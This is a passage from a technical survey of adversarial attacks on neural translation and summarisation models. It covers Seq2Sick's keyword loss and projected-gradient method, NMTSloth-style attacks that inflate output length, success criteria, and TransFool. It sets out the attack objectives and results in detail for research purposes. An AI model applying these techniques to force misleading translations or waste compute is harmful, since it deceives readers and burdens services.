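The gap now measures how far the keyword's logit trails the highest logit among the other words, and the minimum picks the position where the keyword trails least. In the table, "verhaftet" trails "Polizist" by 3.0 at position 1 and "hilft" by 0.8 at position 2. The loss is therefore 0.8, and its gradient depends only on the logits of "verhaftet" and "hilft" at position 2, so the attack can ignore the rest of the output, including thousands of words with no chance of being chosen.

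Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, also choose the position with the smallest gap, but then minimise $-\log p$ for the keyword there. In the example, "verhaftet" has a probability of 24% at position 2, so the loss is 1.41. They choose the position again at every step because each edit changes the translation. When they fixed the position at the start, the success rate dropped sharply.

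With several keywords, *Seq2Sick* sums this loss over them, which can cause what Cheng and colleagues call keyword collision. Suppose the attacker wants both "verhaftet" and "Demonstranten". "Demonstranten" trails by 2.5 at position 1 and by 1.0 at position 2, where "verhaftet" trails by 0.8, so position 2 is the easiest place for both words. The loss is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, but only one word can be output there. Once both keywords score higher than every other word at that position, one's lead equals the other's deficit, so their combined loss there cannot fall below zero.

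Cheng and colleagues prevent this with a mask. If $K$ is the set of keywords, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|K|}\min_{t}\; m_t\Big(\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y\neq k_i} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k_i)}\Big\}\Big)$$

where $m_t(x)$ is infinite if the top word at position $t$ is any keyword in $K$, and otherwise equals $x$. Because of the minimum, an infinite value removes that position from the search. Suppose the attack raises "verhaftet" to 4.5 at position 2, ahead of "hilft" at 4.0. The mask hides position 2, and "Demonstranten" has to compete at position 1.

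As printed, however, the formula also masks position 2 for "verhaftet". The term for "verhaftet" is then the gap of 3.0 at position 1, where the word isn't needed, and the total loss rises from 1.8 to 5.5 when the first keyword succeeds. If "Demonstranten" then leads at position 1, both positions are masked and the loss is infinite, even though the attack has succeeded. Because every position where a keyword leads is masked, no term can be negative and the margin has no effect.

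Hiding a position only from the other keywords would fix this. "Verhaftet" would then keep its lead of 0.5, and the loss would be −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0. The loss could fall to −2 once both keywords led by at least 1. Cheng and colleagues describe the mask as a way to find places for the "remaining keywords", which suggests they meant this version.

### The words the decoder has already written

In that example, placing "Demonstranten" at position 1 would also change the logits at position 2, because the decoder computed them after writing "Polizist", so "verhaftet" might no longer have the highest logit there. Any loss over several output positions has this problem, since an attacker has to choose the words before a position to compute a gradient there.

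Michel and colleagues feed the decoder the reference words, so each term measures the risk of an error when all the earlier words are correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the decoder reads its own top choices. In both cases the gradient treats the earlier words as fixed. With greedy decoding, a small change to the input either leaves the top word unchanged or replaces it, and ordinary differentiation can't capture that jump.

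Beam search, the usual method in translation systems, makes the mismatch larger because it compares partial sentences rather than single words. Suppose an attack raises "verhaftet" to 45% and leaves "hilft" at 40%. Greedy decoding outputs "verhaftet". But if the best next word has a probability of 50% after "verhaftet" and 90% after "hilft", the two continuations score 0.225 and 0.36, and a beam of two ranks the continuation with "hilft" first. The margin in a hinge loss gives some protection. A logit lead of 1 makes "verhaftet" about 2.7 times as probable as "hilft", which would outweigh the later disadvantage of 1.8 to 1.

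Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that correct gradients under beam search would require a model with the search built into its decoder, which would take more computation. Gradients computed for greedy decoding work well enough for an attacker who only wants a bad translation. Their attack on every word used these gradients and cut the BLEU score of a French-to-English model from 37.5 to 5.4, even though the model translated with a beam of four. They expected accurate gradients to matter more for attacks on particular words, and in those experiments the attacked model also used greedy decoding. The success rates they report for those attacks may therefore be too high for a system that uses beam search.

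Attackers can catch these errors by running the model on each altered input. Sadrizadeh and colleagues translate the new sentence after each step of their keyword attack and stop as soon as the keyword appears. The program *malicious_nonsense.py* instead replaces as many input tokens as it can while keeping the translation exactly the same. It computes gradients with the original translation fed in as the earlier words, then decodes the candidates and keeps one only if the output is identical. Feeding in the original translation suits this task unusually well because a successful attack reproduces those words, whereas each success in an attack meant to change the output makes them out of date.

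### Outputs that do not stop

Some attackers care about the length of the output. A decoder does one round of computation per token and stops at the end-of-sentence token or at a preset limit, so a longer output takes more time and energy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, studied 1,455 public translation models and found that almost all of those with a stated limit set it between 500 and 600 tokens, far above normal sentence lengths. Their attack minimises

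$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i^{\text{eos}} + p_i^{o_i}\big)$$

where $p_i^{\text{eos}}$ is the probability of stopping at output position $i$, and $p_i^{o_i}$ is the probability of the word that the model currently writes there. The second term is useful because the chance of stopping depends on the words so far, and changing them may lead the decoder away from its normal ending. The gradient identifies the most influential input token. The attack then tries inserting characters into it or replacing it, runs the model on every candidate, and keeps the one with the longest output.

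Adding a "b" to one German sentence raised its translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. Replacing a single token increased the number of decoding steps by an average of 2,698% on a translator from Helsinki-NLP, 307% on Google's T5 and 25% on a model from AllenAI. Part of the difference may come from the limit on output length, which was 512 tokens for the Helsinki model and 200 for the other two. Lowering the limit is not a good defence, because translations vary so much in length. In a collection of United Nations documents, half of the Russian translations from Chinese were at least 42 tokens long, and the longest had 180.

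*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to nine models and added a black-box version. For one model that writes computer code, adding a single "H" raised the running time from 0.6 to 9.1 seconds.

Length is a useful measure of failure because changing one word may alter the correct translation but is very unlikely to make it 28 times as long, the average increase on the Helsinki model. Success at other goals is harder to judge. *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2023) aims to change how positive or negative a translation seems, for example to make a translated review look more favourable, and measures the change with a neural classifier instead of human readers. Classifiers can be fooled too, so a higher score does not guarantee that a person would read the review differently.

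### The same output under different criteria

For the full policeman sentence, we assume that the model's original translation, "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten", is also the reference. The table applies three criteria to three invented outputs. The BLEU scores ignore commas.

| Output after the attack | Contains "verhaftet" | BLEU at most half | No word in the same place |
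|---|---|---|---|
| Polizist **verhaftet** Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten | Yes | No (0.75) | No |
| **Der** Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten | No | No (0.88) | Yes |
| Polizist **unterstützt Demonstrierende dabei**, die **Ordnung der Versammlung** zu **wahren** | No | Yes (0) | No |

Each output passes exactly one test. The output with "verhaftet" is the only one that would mislead a reader. The output with "Der" just adds "the" to the start of the original. The last output is a paraphrase, "policeman supports demonstrators in maintaining the order of the assembly". Its BLEU score is zero because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference.

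So a success rate of 80% under one criterion may be a stronger or weaker result than 50% under another. The same attack can have very different rates under different criteria. In the earlier comparison of three attacks on an English-to-French transformer, *Seq2Sick* cut BLEU by more than half for 28% of sentences. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues used it to insert "guerre" (war) into French translations, it succeeded for 87%.

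The success criterion may also affect which targets look hard. Ebrahimi and colleagues found it far harder to force the hundredth most likely word than the second. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found the reverse when attacking English-to-French translation, with a success rate of 86% for the hundredth word and 76% for the second. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to replace a particular one and the attack to preserve the rest of the translation. Sadrizadeh and colleagues let the word appear anywhere and did not penalise other changes to the output. The criterion may not explain the whole reversal, because the attacks also differed in other ways, such as editing characters in the first case and replacing whole tokens in the second.

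Michel and colleagues propose a score that also counts the damage to the input. It adds the similarity between the original and altered inputs to the relative fall in the translation's similarity to the reference, and an attack succeeds if the total exceeds 1. If an attack lowers the translation's chrF from 0.60 to 0.45, the relative fall is 0.25. The attack then succeeds if the input similarity is 0.80, which gives a total of 1.05, but fails if it is 0.70, which gives 0.95. Using the relative fall makes language pairs easier to compare, since some have much higher scores than others before any attack. For keyword attacks, they suggest adjusting the similarity scores to reflect whether the keyword is present.

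Results reported under the same name may also come from different attacks. The "Seq2Sick" recipe in TextAttack uses no gradients. It greedily replaces words with neighbours in an embedding space and implements only the non-overlapping goal. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version for the *NMTSloth* comparison because, they said, the original code was not public, although Cheng and colleagues link to it in their paper. With one edit, that version lengthened the Helsinki translator's output by only 4%. This is a poor result for an attack on length, but the translations could still have been wrong.

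## How does the Seq2Sick projected gradient attack work, and how well did it do?

The original *Seq2Sick* attack shifts the embedding of every input word at once, then projects each shifted vector back to a real word before the next step. Cheng and colleagues posted it online in 2018 and published a revised version at the AAAI conference in 2020. It forced a single chosen word into nearly every output they attacked, but usually failed to force three words into a summary. The attack also uses two penalties, group lasso and gradient regularisation, and the evidence for group lasso is much stronger.

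### The objective

Let $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_N$ be the embeddings of the input words and $\mathbb{W}$ the set of embeddings of all real words. The attack looks for a shift $\delta_i$ for each word that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\mathbf{X}+\delta) + \lambda_1\,G(\delta) + \lambda_2\,D(\delta) \quad \text{with every } \mathbf{x}_i+\delta_i \text{ in } \mathbb{W}$$

$L$ is the non-overlapping loss or the keyword loss, and is low when the attack succeeds. $G$ is group lasso, the sum of the lengths of the shifts, $\|\delta_1\| + \dots + \|\delta_N\|$, which discourages the attack from changing many words. $D$ is gradient regularisation, the sum of the distances from each of the $N$ shifted vectors to its nearest embedding in $\mathbb{W}$. The constraint at the end requires every shifted vector to be the embedding of a real word. Cheng and colleagues set both weights, $\lambda_1$ and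 $\lambda_2$, to 1 in their keyword attacks.

### One iteration

With two misprints corrected, each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the model on the current sentence and compute the gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ of $L$ with respect to each shift. One backward pass gives all of them.
2. Shorten each existing shift by $\eta\lambda_1$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If a shift is no longer than that, set it to zero.
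3. Take a gradient step, $\mathbf{y}_i = \delta_i - \eta\,\mathbf{g}_i$.
4. Find the real word whose embedding is nearest to $\mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{y}_i$. The difference between that embedding and $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the new $\delta_i$.

Step 3 of the pseudocode has a plus sign in both the online and AAAI versions. It should be a minus, because the attack minimises its loss. A plus is correct in the image attack of Mądry and colleagues, which is meant to raise the loss on the correct label. In *Seq2Sick* it would lower the keywords' scores relative to those of other words. Such an attack could hardly have reached success rates near 100%, so the mistake is probably only in the printed pseudocode.

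The other misprint is in step 2, where the pseudocode sets every shift to zero before checking whether it is long enough to keep. This would undo all earlier changes. The step that zeroes a shift evidently belongs in an "else" branch, for shifts that fail the check.

### Why group lasso leaves most words alone

An attacker who wants to change only a few words needs most of the shifts to be exactly zero. Many image attacks penalise the squared length of the change, but Cheng and colleagues point out that this would make almost every shift in a sentence nonzero. For a shift of length $r$, the squared penalty $r^2$ has a slope of $2r$, which shrinks to zero as the shift gets shorter, so even a very weak gradient moves a word a little. The plain length $r$ has a slope of 1 however short the shift is, so a word stays where it is unless its gradient is stronger than $\lambda_1$.

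Suppose a gradient step has moved three words by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the penalty's weight times the step size is 0.4. With a squared penalty, the shrinkage step divides every shift by $1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.8$. With group lasso, it subtracts 0.4 from each shift, stopping at zero.

| Shift after the gradient step | After the squared penalty | After group lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
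| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 |

Both penalties reduce the largest shift to the same length, but only group lasso removes the other two. The "group" is the set of numbers in one word's embedding. An ordinary lasso penalises each number separately, so it could set most of them to zero while leaving a few. That wouldn't help, because a vector with even one altered number no longer matches the original word.

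Shifts of 0.17 and 0.06 would probably be too short to reach another word, so projection would return them to zero even without group lasso. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) describes this effect in a related attack on translation, where the gradient step moves every token but projection returns most of them to where they started. Group lasso is therefore useful only if it removes changes that would otherwise survive projection.

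The order of the steps also matters. A word that the attack has not yet changed has a shift of zero, so shrinking the shift in step 2 does nothing, and the gradient step then moves the word at full strength. In the printed order, group lasso can therefore only help reverse a change later, not prevent a new one. Methods of this kind usually take the gradient step first, so that the shrinkage also limits new changes.

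### Steps that are too short

In an invented example, a vocabulary has three words, with "big" embedded at (0, 0), "large" at (1, 0) and "green" at (0, 2). The input contains "big", and the gradient step points towards "large".

A step of 0.4 ends at (0.4, 0), which is 0.4 from "big" and 0.6 from "large", so projection returns it to "big". If no other word has changed, the next iteration starts from the same sentence and computes the same gradient and step, so the attack stays stuck however many iterations it runs. A step of 0.6 ends at (0.6, 0), which is closer to "large", so the word changes in one iteration.

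Small steps add up in an image attack, but in Seq2Sick a step is lost unless it gets past the halfway point to another word. The step size therefore has to suit the distances between embeddings, which differ from one model to another. The AAAI article gives neither the step size nor the number of iterations, so anyone who runs the attack on a new model has to tune both.

The same problem arises when engineers store a network's numbers at low precision to save memory. *Training Quantized Nets* (2017) warns that the weights may never change if a program rounds each one to the nearest permitted value after every update and the updates are much smaller than the gaps between those values. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) finds a similar effect in the running averages of squared gradients that some training algorithms keep. Its theory predicts that, in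 8-bit and 4-bit formats, rounding cancels almost every update once the averages settle. Larger gradients don't help, because the gaps between the permitted values grow with the averages. The gaps between word embeddings are fixed, so an attacker can overcome the problem by taking larger steps.

Another solution is to keep the steps that projection would discard. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), which uses gradients to find useful text prompts, keeps an unrounded vector alongside the real words. It computes the gradient at the real words but adds the step to the unrounded vector. After two steps of 0.4, that vector is at (0.8, 0), so projection changes "big" to "large".

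Shrinkage can stall in the same way. Suppose "large" has replaced "big" and the gradient is now zero. Shortening the shift by 0.2 moves the vector to (0.8, 0), which projection sends back to "large", while shortening it by 0.6 moves the vector to (0.4, 0), which projection sends to "big".

### Projection as a choice between swaps

The example also suggests a connection to HotFlip, which scores every possible swap with a linear estimate. Suppose a word has embedding $\mathbf{e}$, and ignore the shrinkage. *Seq2Sick* picks the word $\mathbf{e}'$ that is nearest to $\mathbf{e} - \eta\,\mathbf{g}$. Expanding the squared distance gives

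$$\|\mathbf{e} - \eta\,\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{e}'\|^2 = \|\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}\|^2 + 2\eta\,(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e})^{\top}\mathbf{g} + \eta^2\|\mathbf{g}\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every candidate. Dividing the rest by $-2\eta$ shows that the nearest word is the one with the highest value of

$$-(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e})^{\top}\mathbf{g} \;-\; \frac{\|\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}\|^2}{2\eta}$$

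The first part is HotFlip's estimate of how much the swap would lower the loss. The second is a penalty for distance, which gets weaker as the step size grows, so with a very large step size the attack would choose the same word as HotFlip.

Let the gradient at "big" be (−1, −1), so that moving towards either of the other words should lower the loss. The scores are then:

| Candidate | Estimated fall in loss | Score, $\eta = 0.4$ | Score, $\eta = 0.6$ | Score, $\eta = 2$ |
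|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| large | 1 | −0.25 | **0.17** | 0.75 |
| green | 2 | −3.00 | −1.33 | **1.00** |

The smallest step size leaves the word unchanged, the middle one replaces it with the near neighbour, and the largest replaces it with the distant word. A small step size therefore works much like Michel and colleagues' rule that a replacement must be a near neighbour of the original word.

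Unlike greedy search, *Seq2Sick* makes this choice for every word in the sentence at once. Cheng and colleagues present this as its main advantage over earlier attacks, which looked for one best word and position at each step. It can also reverse a change in a later iteration. The drawback is that, like a one-shot attack, it chooses each change independently of the others. The next gradient takes the new sentence into account but may push the attack straight back to the previous one. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard warn that projecting after every step can trap an attack in a loop of sentences it has already tried.

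### A penalty that is always zero

Cheng and colleagues added gradient regularisation because they found that the search often drifted into regions with few or no word embeddings. The penalty is meant to keep the vectors close to real words. In the objective as written, however, it can't affect the answer. The constraint permits only real words, whose distance to the nearest real word is zero, so the penalty is zero for every permitted sentence.

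The penalty doesn't help the search either, at least as the pseudocode describes it, because the pseudocode computes only the gradient of $L$ and never uses $\lambda_2$. Including the penalty wouldn't help, since each iteration ends by projecting onto real words and the next gradient is computed there. At a real word, the distance to the nearest word is zero and rises equally in all directions, so the penalty would favour no direction.

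Applying the penalty between the gradient step and projection would make no difference, because moving a point towards its nearest word never makes a different word the nearest. At (0.6, 0), for example, the penalty equals 0.4 and pulls the vector towards "large", which projection would choose anyway. The penalty could matter only if the program took several gradient steps between projections, since it could then keep the vectors from drifting away from the words.

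### Models and test sets

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on summarisation and English-to-German translation. For both tasks, they trained word-level LSTM models with attention in the decoder. The summarisation model was trained on 380,000 pairs of texts and headlines from Gigaword. It had two layers of 500 hidden units each and used beam search of width five. They attacked it on 1,000 texts from Gigaword and on two standard summarisation sets, DUC2003 (624 texts) and DUC2004 (500 texts).

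The translation model learned from 453,000 sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings, web pages and news commentary. The 500 test sentences came from Multi30k, a collection of photo captions such as "A child is splashing in the water". The model translated this caption as "Ein Kind im Wasser" ("a child in the water"), leaving out the splashing. A model trained on speeches and news may translate captions badly even without an attack, so some of the attack's success in translation may come from the mismatch between training and test text.

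For the keyword attacks, Seq2Sick picked target words at random from the output vocabulary after removing common words such as "the". An attack succeeded only if all its keywords appeared in the output.

### Success rates

The table gives the success rate for each goal, with the average number of changed input words in brackets.

| Goal | Gigaword | DUC2003 | DUC2004 | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
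| Different word in every place | 86.0% (2.17) | 85.2% (2.90) | 84.2% (2.50) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.04) | 99.6% (2.25) | 99.6% (2.21) | 100.0% (1.8) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (4.96) | 87.6% (5.57) | 87.8% (5.1) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.86) | 38.3% (9.35) | 37.4% (9.3) | 69.6% (5.3) |
| Average input length in words | 30.1 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 11.5 |

According to the abstract, the attack succeeds by changing fewer than three words. That is true of the non-overlapping attack on summarisation and of attacks with one keyword, but not of the other experiments. The share of words changed also depends on the length of the input. The non-overlapping attack changed 7% to 8% of the words in the summarisation texts, but 30% of the words in the average caption. BLEU between the original and altered inputs was 0.77 to 0.83 for the summarisation texts and 0.35 for the captions.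 With three keywords, the attack changed almost half of each caption.

If each keyword succeeded independently at the single-keyword rate, all three would succeed on 99.4% of Gigaword texts. The actual rate was 43.0%, so the keywords must interfere with each other. One likely reason is that the outputs are short. Most of the original headlines that Cheng and colleagues print have five to nine words, so three random keywords would take up a third or more of the headline. Translations of captions are often longer, which may be why three keywords succeeded more often there. The printed mask also wrongly hides a position from the keyword that already scores highest there, and if the program contained this error, it would hurt attacks with several keywords too.

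The high success rates include some outputs that aren't clearly wrong. One news text reports that Slobodan Milosevic has ordered most of his army back to barracks and may avoid an attack by NATO. The model's original headline was "milosevic orders army back to barracks". After the attack replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", the headline was "nato may not attack kosovo". No word is in its old place, so this counts as a success, but the new headline is a reasonable summary of another part of the same sentence. The non-overlapping criterion is easier to meet for summaries than it seems, because one text can have several good headlines with no words in common.

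A keyword can also appear in the output because the attack has put its meaning into the input. In one translation example, the targets were "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits), and the original caption described two men in swim trunks jumping on a beach. The attack replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes", and both targets appeared in the German translation. "Hund" is the correct translation of "dog", but "sitzt" is an error, since nobody in the altered caption sits. The 100% success rate for single keywords includes both kinds of result.

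Sadrizadeh and colleagues had less success with the attack when they ran it on transformers that translated sentences averaging 26 or 27 words. With the word for "war" as the target, it succeeded for 87% of sentences in French but only 27% in German, compared with 100% for single keywords in the original English-to-German experiment. German doesn't seem to be harder in general, because the success rate was between 62% and 69% in both languages when the target was the second, tenth or hundredth most likely word at some position. The success rate for one keyword may therefore depend as much on the keyword as on the attack.

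The two experiments also differed in model type, sentence length and probably tuning. Model type is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Cheng and colleagues found a drop of only 17% when they tested a transformer themselves. They say the attack is slow mainly because it compares each shifted vector with every word in the vocabulary, and they suggest using an approximate search instead.

Cheng and colleagues conclude from their results that seq2seq models are more robust than image classifiers, because seq2seq models take discrete input and have an almost unlimited range of outputs. Both properties make an attack harder, but they describe the attacker's task more than the quality of the model. A seq2seq model that made serious mistakes after every small edit would still have both. The low success rate for three keywords is also weak evidence of robustness, because an attack can fail to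 find a suitable input even when one exists.

### Removing one component at a time

The AAAI article calls projection, group lasso and gradient regularisation "three important techniques" and mentions experiments to test each one, but omits the results. Those results are in the first online version, in which Cheng and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time.

Without projection during the search, the attack almost never succeeded. This fits Seq2Sick's finding that rounding only at the end failed on all 100 Gigaword texts tested. With projection after every step, the attack always computes its gradient at a real sentence and then chooses among real words.

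Occasional projection may not be enough to find real tokens that work. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that optimises an artificial embedding to keep a model from finishing its reasoning. The attack failed when the researchers replaced the embedding with real tokens, so they tried projecting it onto the nearest tokens at regular intervals during the search. The loss jumped at each projection and then recovered, but the jumps did not shrink over time. Between projections, the search kept finding embeddings that worked but did not match any real token.

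Removing group lasso raised the average number of changed words from about 5 to 16.5, or roughly half of a typical input. This is strong evidence that the penalty keeps more words unchanged than projection can alone. It also shows that projection helps, since about half of the words stayed the same without the penalty.

The case for gradient regularisation is much weaker, because removing it made little difference in most tests. The clearest effect was on Gigaword with two keywords, where the success rate fell from 96.5% to 92.8%. If both runs covered all 1,000 texts, that is 37 more failures, probably too many to be explained by the choice of texts. So there is some support for the article's claim that the technique improves the success rate, but the gain is small.

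The gain also came with a drop in similarity between the original and altered texts, by the article's own measure. BLEU was 0.523 with gradient regularisation and 0.707 without it, although the attack changed the same number of words on average. The score may be higher without regularisation only because the changes were closer together. In a 30-word text, five isolated changes give a BLEU of about 0.51, while five in a row give about 0.77 because they break fewer of the shared word sequences.

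It is hard to say why gradient regularisation had any effect, since the printed algorithm never uses it. The program may have taken several gradient steps between projections, which would let the penalty affect the result. Or the two runs may have differed in some other way, such as the random choice of keywords.

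## What did later projected gradient attacks on translation change?

*TransFool* (2023) keeps Seq2Sick's cycle of a gradient step followed by projection onto real words. Sadrizadeh and colleagues changed how the attack measures similarity between tokens, added a penalty for unnatural text, and kept small steps that projection would otherwise cancel. Their attack cut the BLEU score by more than half for 69% of sentences in English-to-French translation. The same group later replaced projection with sampling, and then built an attack that needs no gradients. Some attacks from 2026 no longer try to preserve the input's meaning.

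### An objective with three terms

TransFool minimises

$$L_{\text{Adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{Sim}} + \beta L_{\text{LM}}$$

$L_{\text{Adv}}$ is the average log-probability of the words in the reference translation, so lowering it makes that translation less likely. It is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, and the attacker needs a correct translation to compute it.

$L_{\text{Sim}}$ measures how far the altered sentence has moved from the original. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a language model's vector for the original token at position $i$ and $\mathbf{v}'_i$ is its vector for the altered one, then for a sentence of $k$ tokens

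$$L_{\text{Sim}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1 - \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}'_i)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so an unchanged token adds nothing. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the altered sentence under the language model, which is the logarithm of its perplexity.

The similarity and fluency terms partly conflict. Raising $\alpha$ produced sentences closer to the originals but fewer successful attacks. Raising $\beta$ had the opposite effect, since a fluent sentence need not resemble the one it replaces.

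Sadrizadeh and colleagues expect the similarity term to leave most tokens unchanged, which Seq2Sick used group lasso to do. Cosine distance is poorly suited to this because it is about $\theta^2/2$ for a small angle $\theta$. Like a squared penalty, it barely discourages a token's first small shift, so projection has to keep most tokens unchanged.

### Projection in a language model's space

A translation model's embeddings are trained for translation, so tokens with nearby embeddings may differ in meaning. A language model's embeddings reflect similarity in meaning better, but they form a separate space, and the attacker takes gradient steps in the translation model's space.

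To connect the two embedding spaces, Sadrizadeh and colleagues took a pretrained language model and replaced its embedding table with a linear layer, $FC$, that maps the translation model's embeddings into the language model's space. They trained $FC$ and the language model together to predict the next token in Wikipedia text. $FC$ can convert any vector in the translation space, even one that matches no token, so all three terms depend on the same vectors and the attack can compute one gradient for their sum.

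Projection uses the same layer. If $\mathbf{e}_{g,i}$ is the shifted vector at position $i$, the attack picks the real token whose embedding $\mathbf{e}$ gives the highest value of

$$\cos\big(FC(\mathbf{e}),\, FC(\mathbf{e}_{g,i})\big)$$

The cosine ignores length, so the attack can choose a different token from the one nearest by straight-line distance. Suppose the converted vector is (0.6, 0.3) and two tokens convert to (0.6, 0) and (2, 1). The first token is 0.3 away and the second is almost 1.6 away, but the attack chooses the second because it lies in the same direction as the converted vector.

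A language model learns which tokens appear in similar contexts, and these need not be synonyms. In one example, TransFool replaces "Oregon" with "Quebec".

### Keeping the small steps

TransFool deals with Seq2Sick's lost steps and loops by keeping a list of the sentences it has produced. If projection gives a sentence that is not on the list, the attack moves its vectors to that sentence's embeddings. Otherwise it continues from the vectors the gradient step produced. This rule is clearest in the pseudocode of the group's later keyword attack.

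In the earlier example, "big" is at (0, 0), "large" is at (1, 0), and each gradient step moves the vector 0.4 towards "large". For simplicity, the table uses straight-line distance and assumes a constant gradient.

| Iteration | Vector after the gradient step | Projection | New sentence? | Next starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0) | big | Yes | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | big | No | (0.4, 0) |
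| 3 | (0.8, 0) | large | Yes | (1, 0) |

The list starts empty, so the original sentence counts as new the first time and the first step is lost. Later steps add up, and "large" replaces "big" in the third iteration. The rule also breaks loops, because returning to a sentence no longer resets the search.

It has two drawbacks. First, while the vectors lie between words, the gradient describes the loss for an input that is not a real sentence. Seq2Sick avoids this by projecting at every step. Second, accepting a new sentence resets every position, so a token that is partway to a replacement loses its progress when another token changes.

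The list also saves computation, because the attack only needs to translate new sentences. It translates about 27 sentences per input on average, runs for at most 500 iterations, and stops once the BLEU score is at most 40% of its original value.

### Results with access to gradients

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked the Marian translation models and the multilingual model mBART50, all of them transformers. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score by more than half. They compared against an adapted Seq2Sick and Michel and colleagues' method of replacing important words with near neighbours. The table shows English-to-French results, all for Marian except the mBART50 success rate.

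| Attack | Success, Marian | Success, mBART50 | Similarity | Perplexity | Tokens changed | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 60.7% | 0.85 | 182 | 13.9% | 26.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 36.5% | 30.8% | 0.82 | 390 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| Adapted Seq2Sick | 27.0% | 25.5% | 0.75 | 175 | 14.0% | 38.9 |

Similarity is the cosine between vectors that a separate neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, assigns to the original and altered sentences. TransFool did about as well in other languages, with success rates against Marian of 69.5% for German and 73.8% for Chinese. It also worked on models whose gradients it did not use.

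On Marian, Seq2Sick's successful attacks have an average perplexity of 649 and a similarity of 0.56. Including failed attacks raises the similarity and lowers the perplexity to 175, which makes its text seem the most natural of the methods compared. Successful nearest-neighbour attacks average 747 and 0.76. TransFool's successful attacks average 230 and 0.83, much closer to its overall figures, so its successes do not depend on unusually garbled inputs.

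The result also holds with beam search and with a measure other than BLEU. TransFool's success rate on Marian was 69.3% with greedy decoding, which keeps one partial translation, and 68.1% with beam search that kept six. The rate was 72.6% when the researchers scored translations with BLEURT-20, a neural measure that follows human judgments more closely than BLEU. Both measures compare the output with the original reference, so a correct translation of a changed word can lower either score.

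The comparison is unfair to Seq2Sick, which was designed for targeted attacks and not to lower BLEU, whereas TransFool checks each new sentence against nearly the same criterion used to judge success. The nearest-neighbour attack is a fairer comparison because it was designed to damage translations in general. TransFool succeeded almost twice as often as that attack but took 18 times as long.

### How much does the language model help?

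In a further test, Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured token similarity with the translation model's own embeddings instead of the language model's.

| Attack on Marian, English to French | Embeddings | Success | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | Language model | 69.5% | 0.85 | 177 |
| TransFool | Translation model | 68.3% | 0.78 | 193 |
| Nearest neighbours | Language model | 32.1% | 0.85 | 247 |
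| Nearest neighbours | Translation model | 36.7% | 0.82 | 376 |

For TransFool, the language model's embeddings raise similarity from 0.78 to 0.85 at about the same success rate. The rates match because the researchers retuned the version without those embeddings until it succeeded about as often, so the test does not show that adding the embeddings alone would leave the success rate unchanged. The nearest-neighbour attack also gained similarity, but its success rate fell by between four and five percentage points.

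Sadrizadeh and colleagues call the language-model embeddings the main difference between TransFool and Seq2Sick. The embeddings may explain much of the gain in similarity but not the gain in success rate, since TransFool succeeded 68% of the time without them, compared with 27% for the adapted Seq2Sick. The higher success rate more likely comes from a loss that suits the goal and the rule about new sentences. No experiment in the paper removes that rule, so its contribution is unknown.

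The language model's training text also affects the attack. Further training the model on sentences from the translation dataset lowered perplexity from 177 to 152, but it also lowered the success rate from 69.5% to 61.1%, because a stricter standard for natural text leaves the attack fewer sentences to choose from.

### Forcing a keyword into the translation

The targeted attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues uses the same projection and the same rule about new sentences, but it drops the fluency term and replaces the translation loss with the keyword loss described earlier. Seq2Sick was designed for this kind of attack, and the gap between the two methods narrows in most cases. With "guerre" (war) as the target, the newer attack succeeded for 99% of sentences, compared with 87% for Seq2Sick, and took 8.2 seconds per sentence instead of 38.4. With the second most likely French word as the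 target, its lead was seven percentage points. The gap remained wide for the German target "krieg" (war), where the newer attack succeeded for 84% of sentences and Seq2Sick for 27%.

The new attack also tried each sentence up to three times, with a smaller penalty for dissimilarity each time. This helps with difficult keywords but leads to larger changes. Similarity was 0.77 when the keyword was "krieg", compared with 0.90 when it was the second most likely word.

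One example shows two ways for a target keyword to appear in a translation. The source sentence mentions a "rescue package", and the target keyword is "programme". Seq2Sick changed "package" to "Programs", so the French "programmes" was just a translation of the new word. The new attack left "package" unchanged and replaced "bureaucracy", at the end of the sentence, with the fragment "workforc". Marian then translated "rescue package" as "programme de sauvetage" instead of "plan de sauvetage". This effect is more interesting because a distant edit altered the translation of an unchanged word, but it is hardly an error, since both French phrases are reasonable translations.

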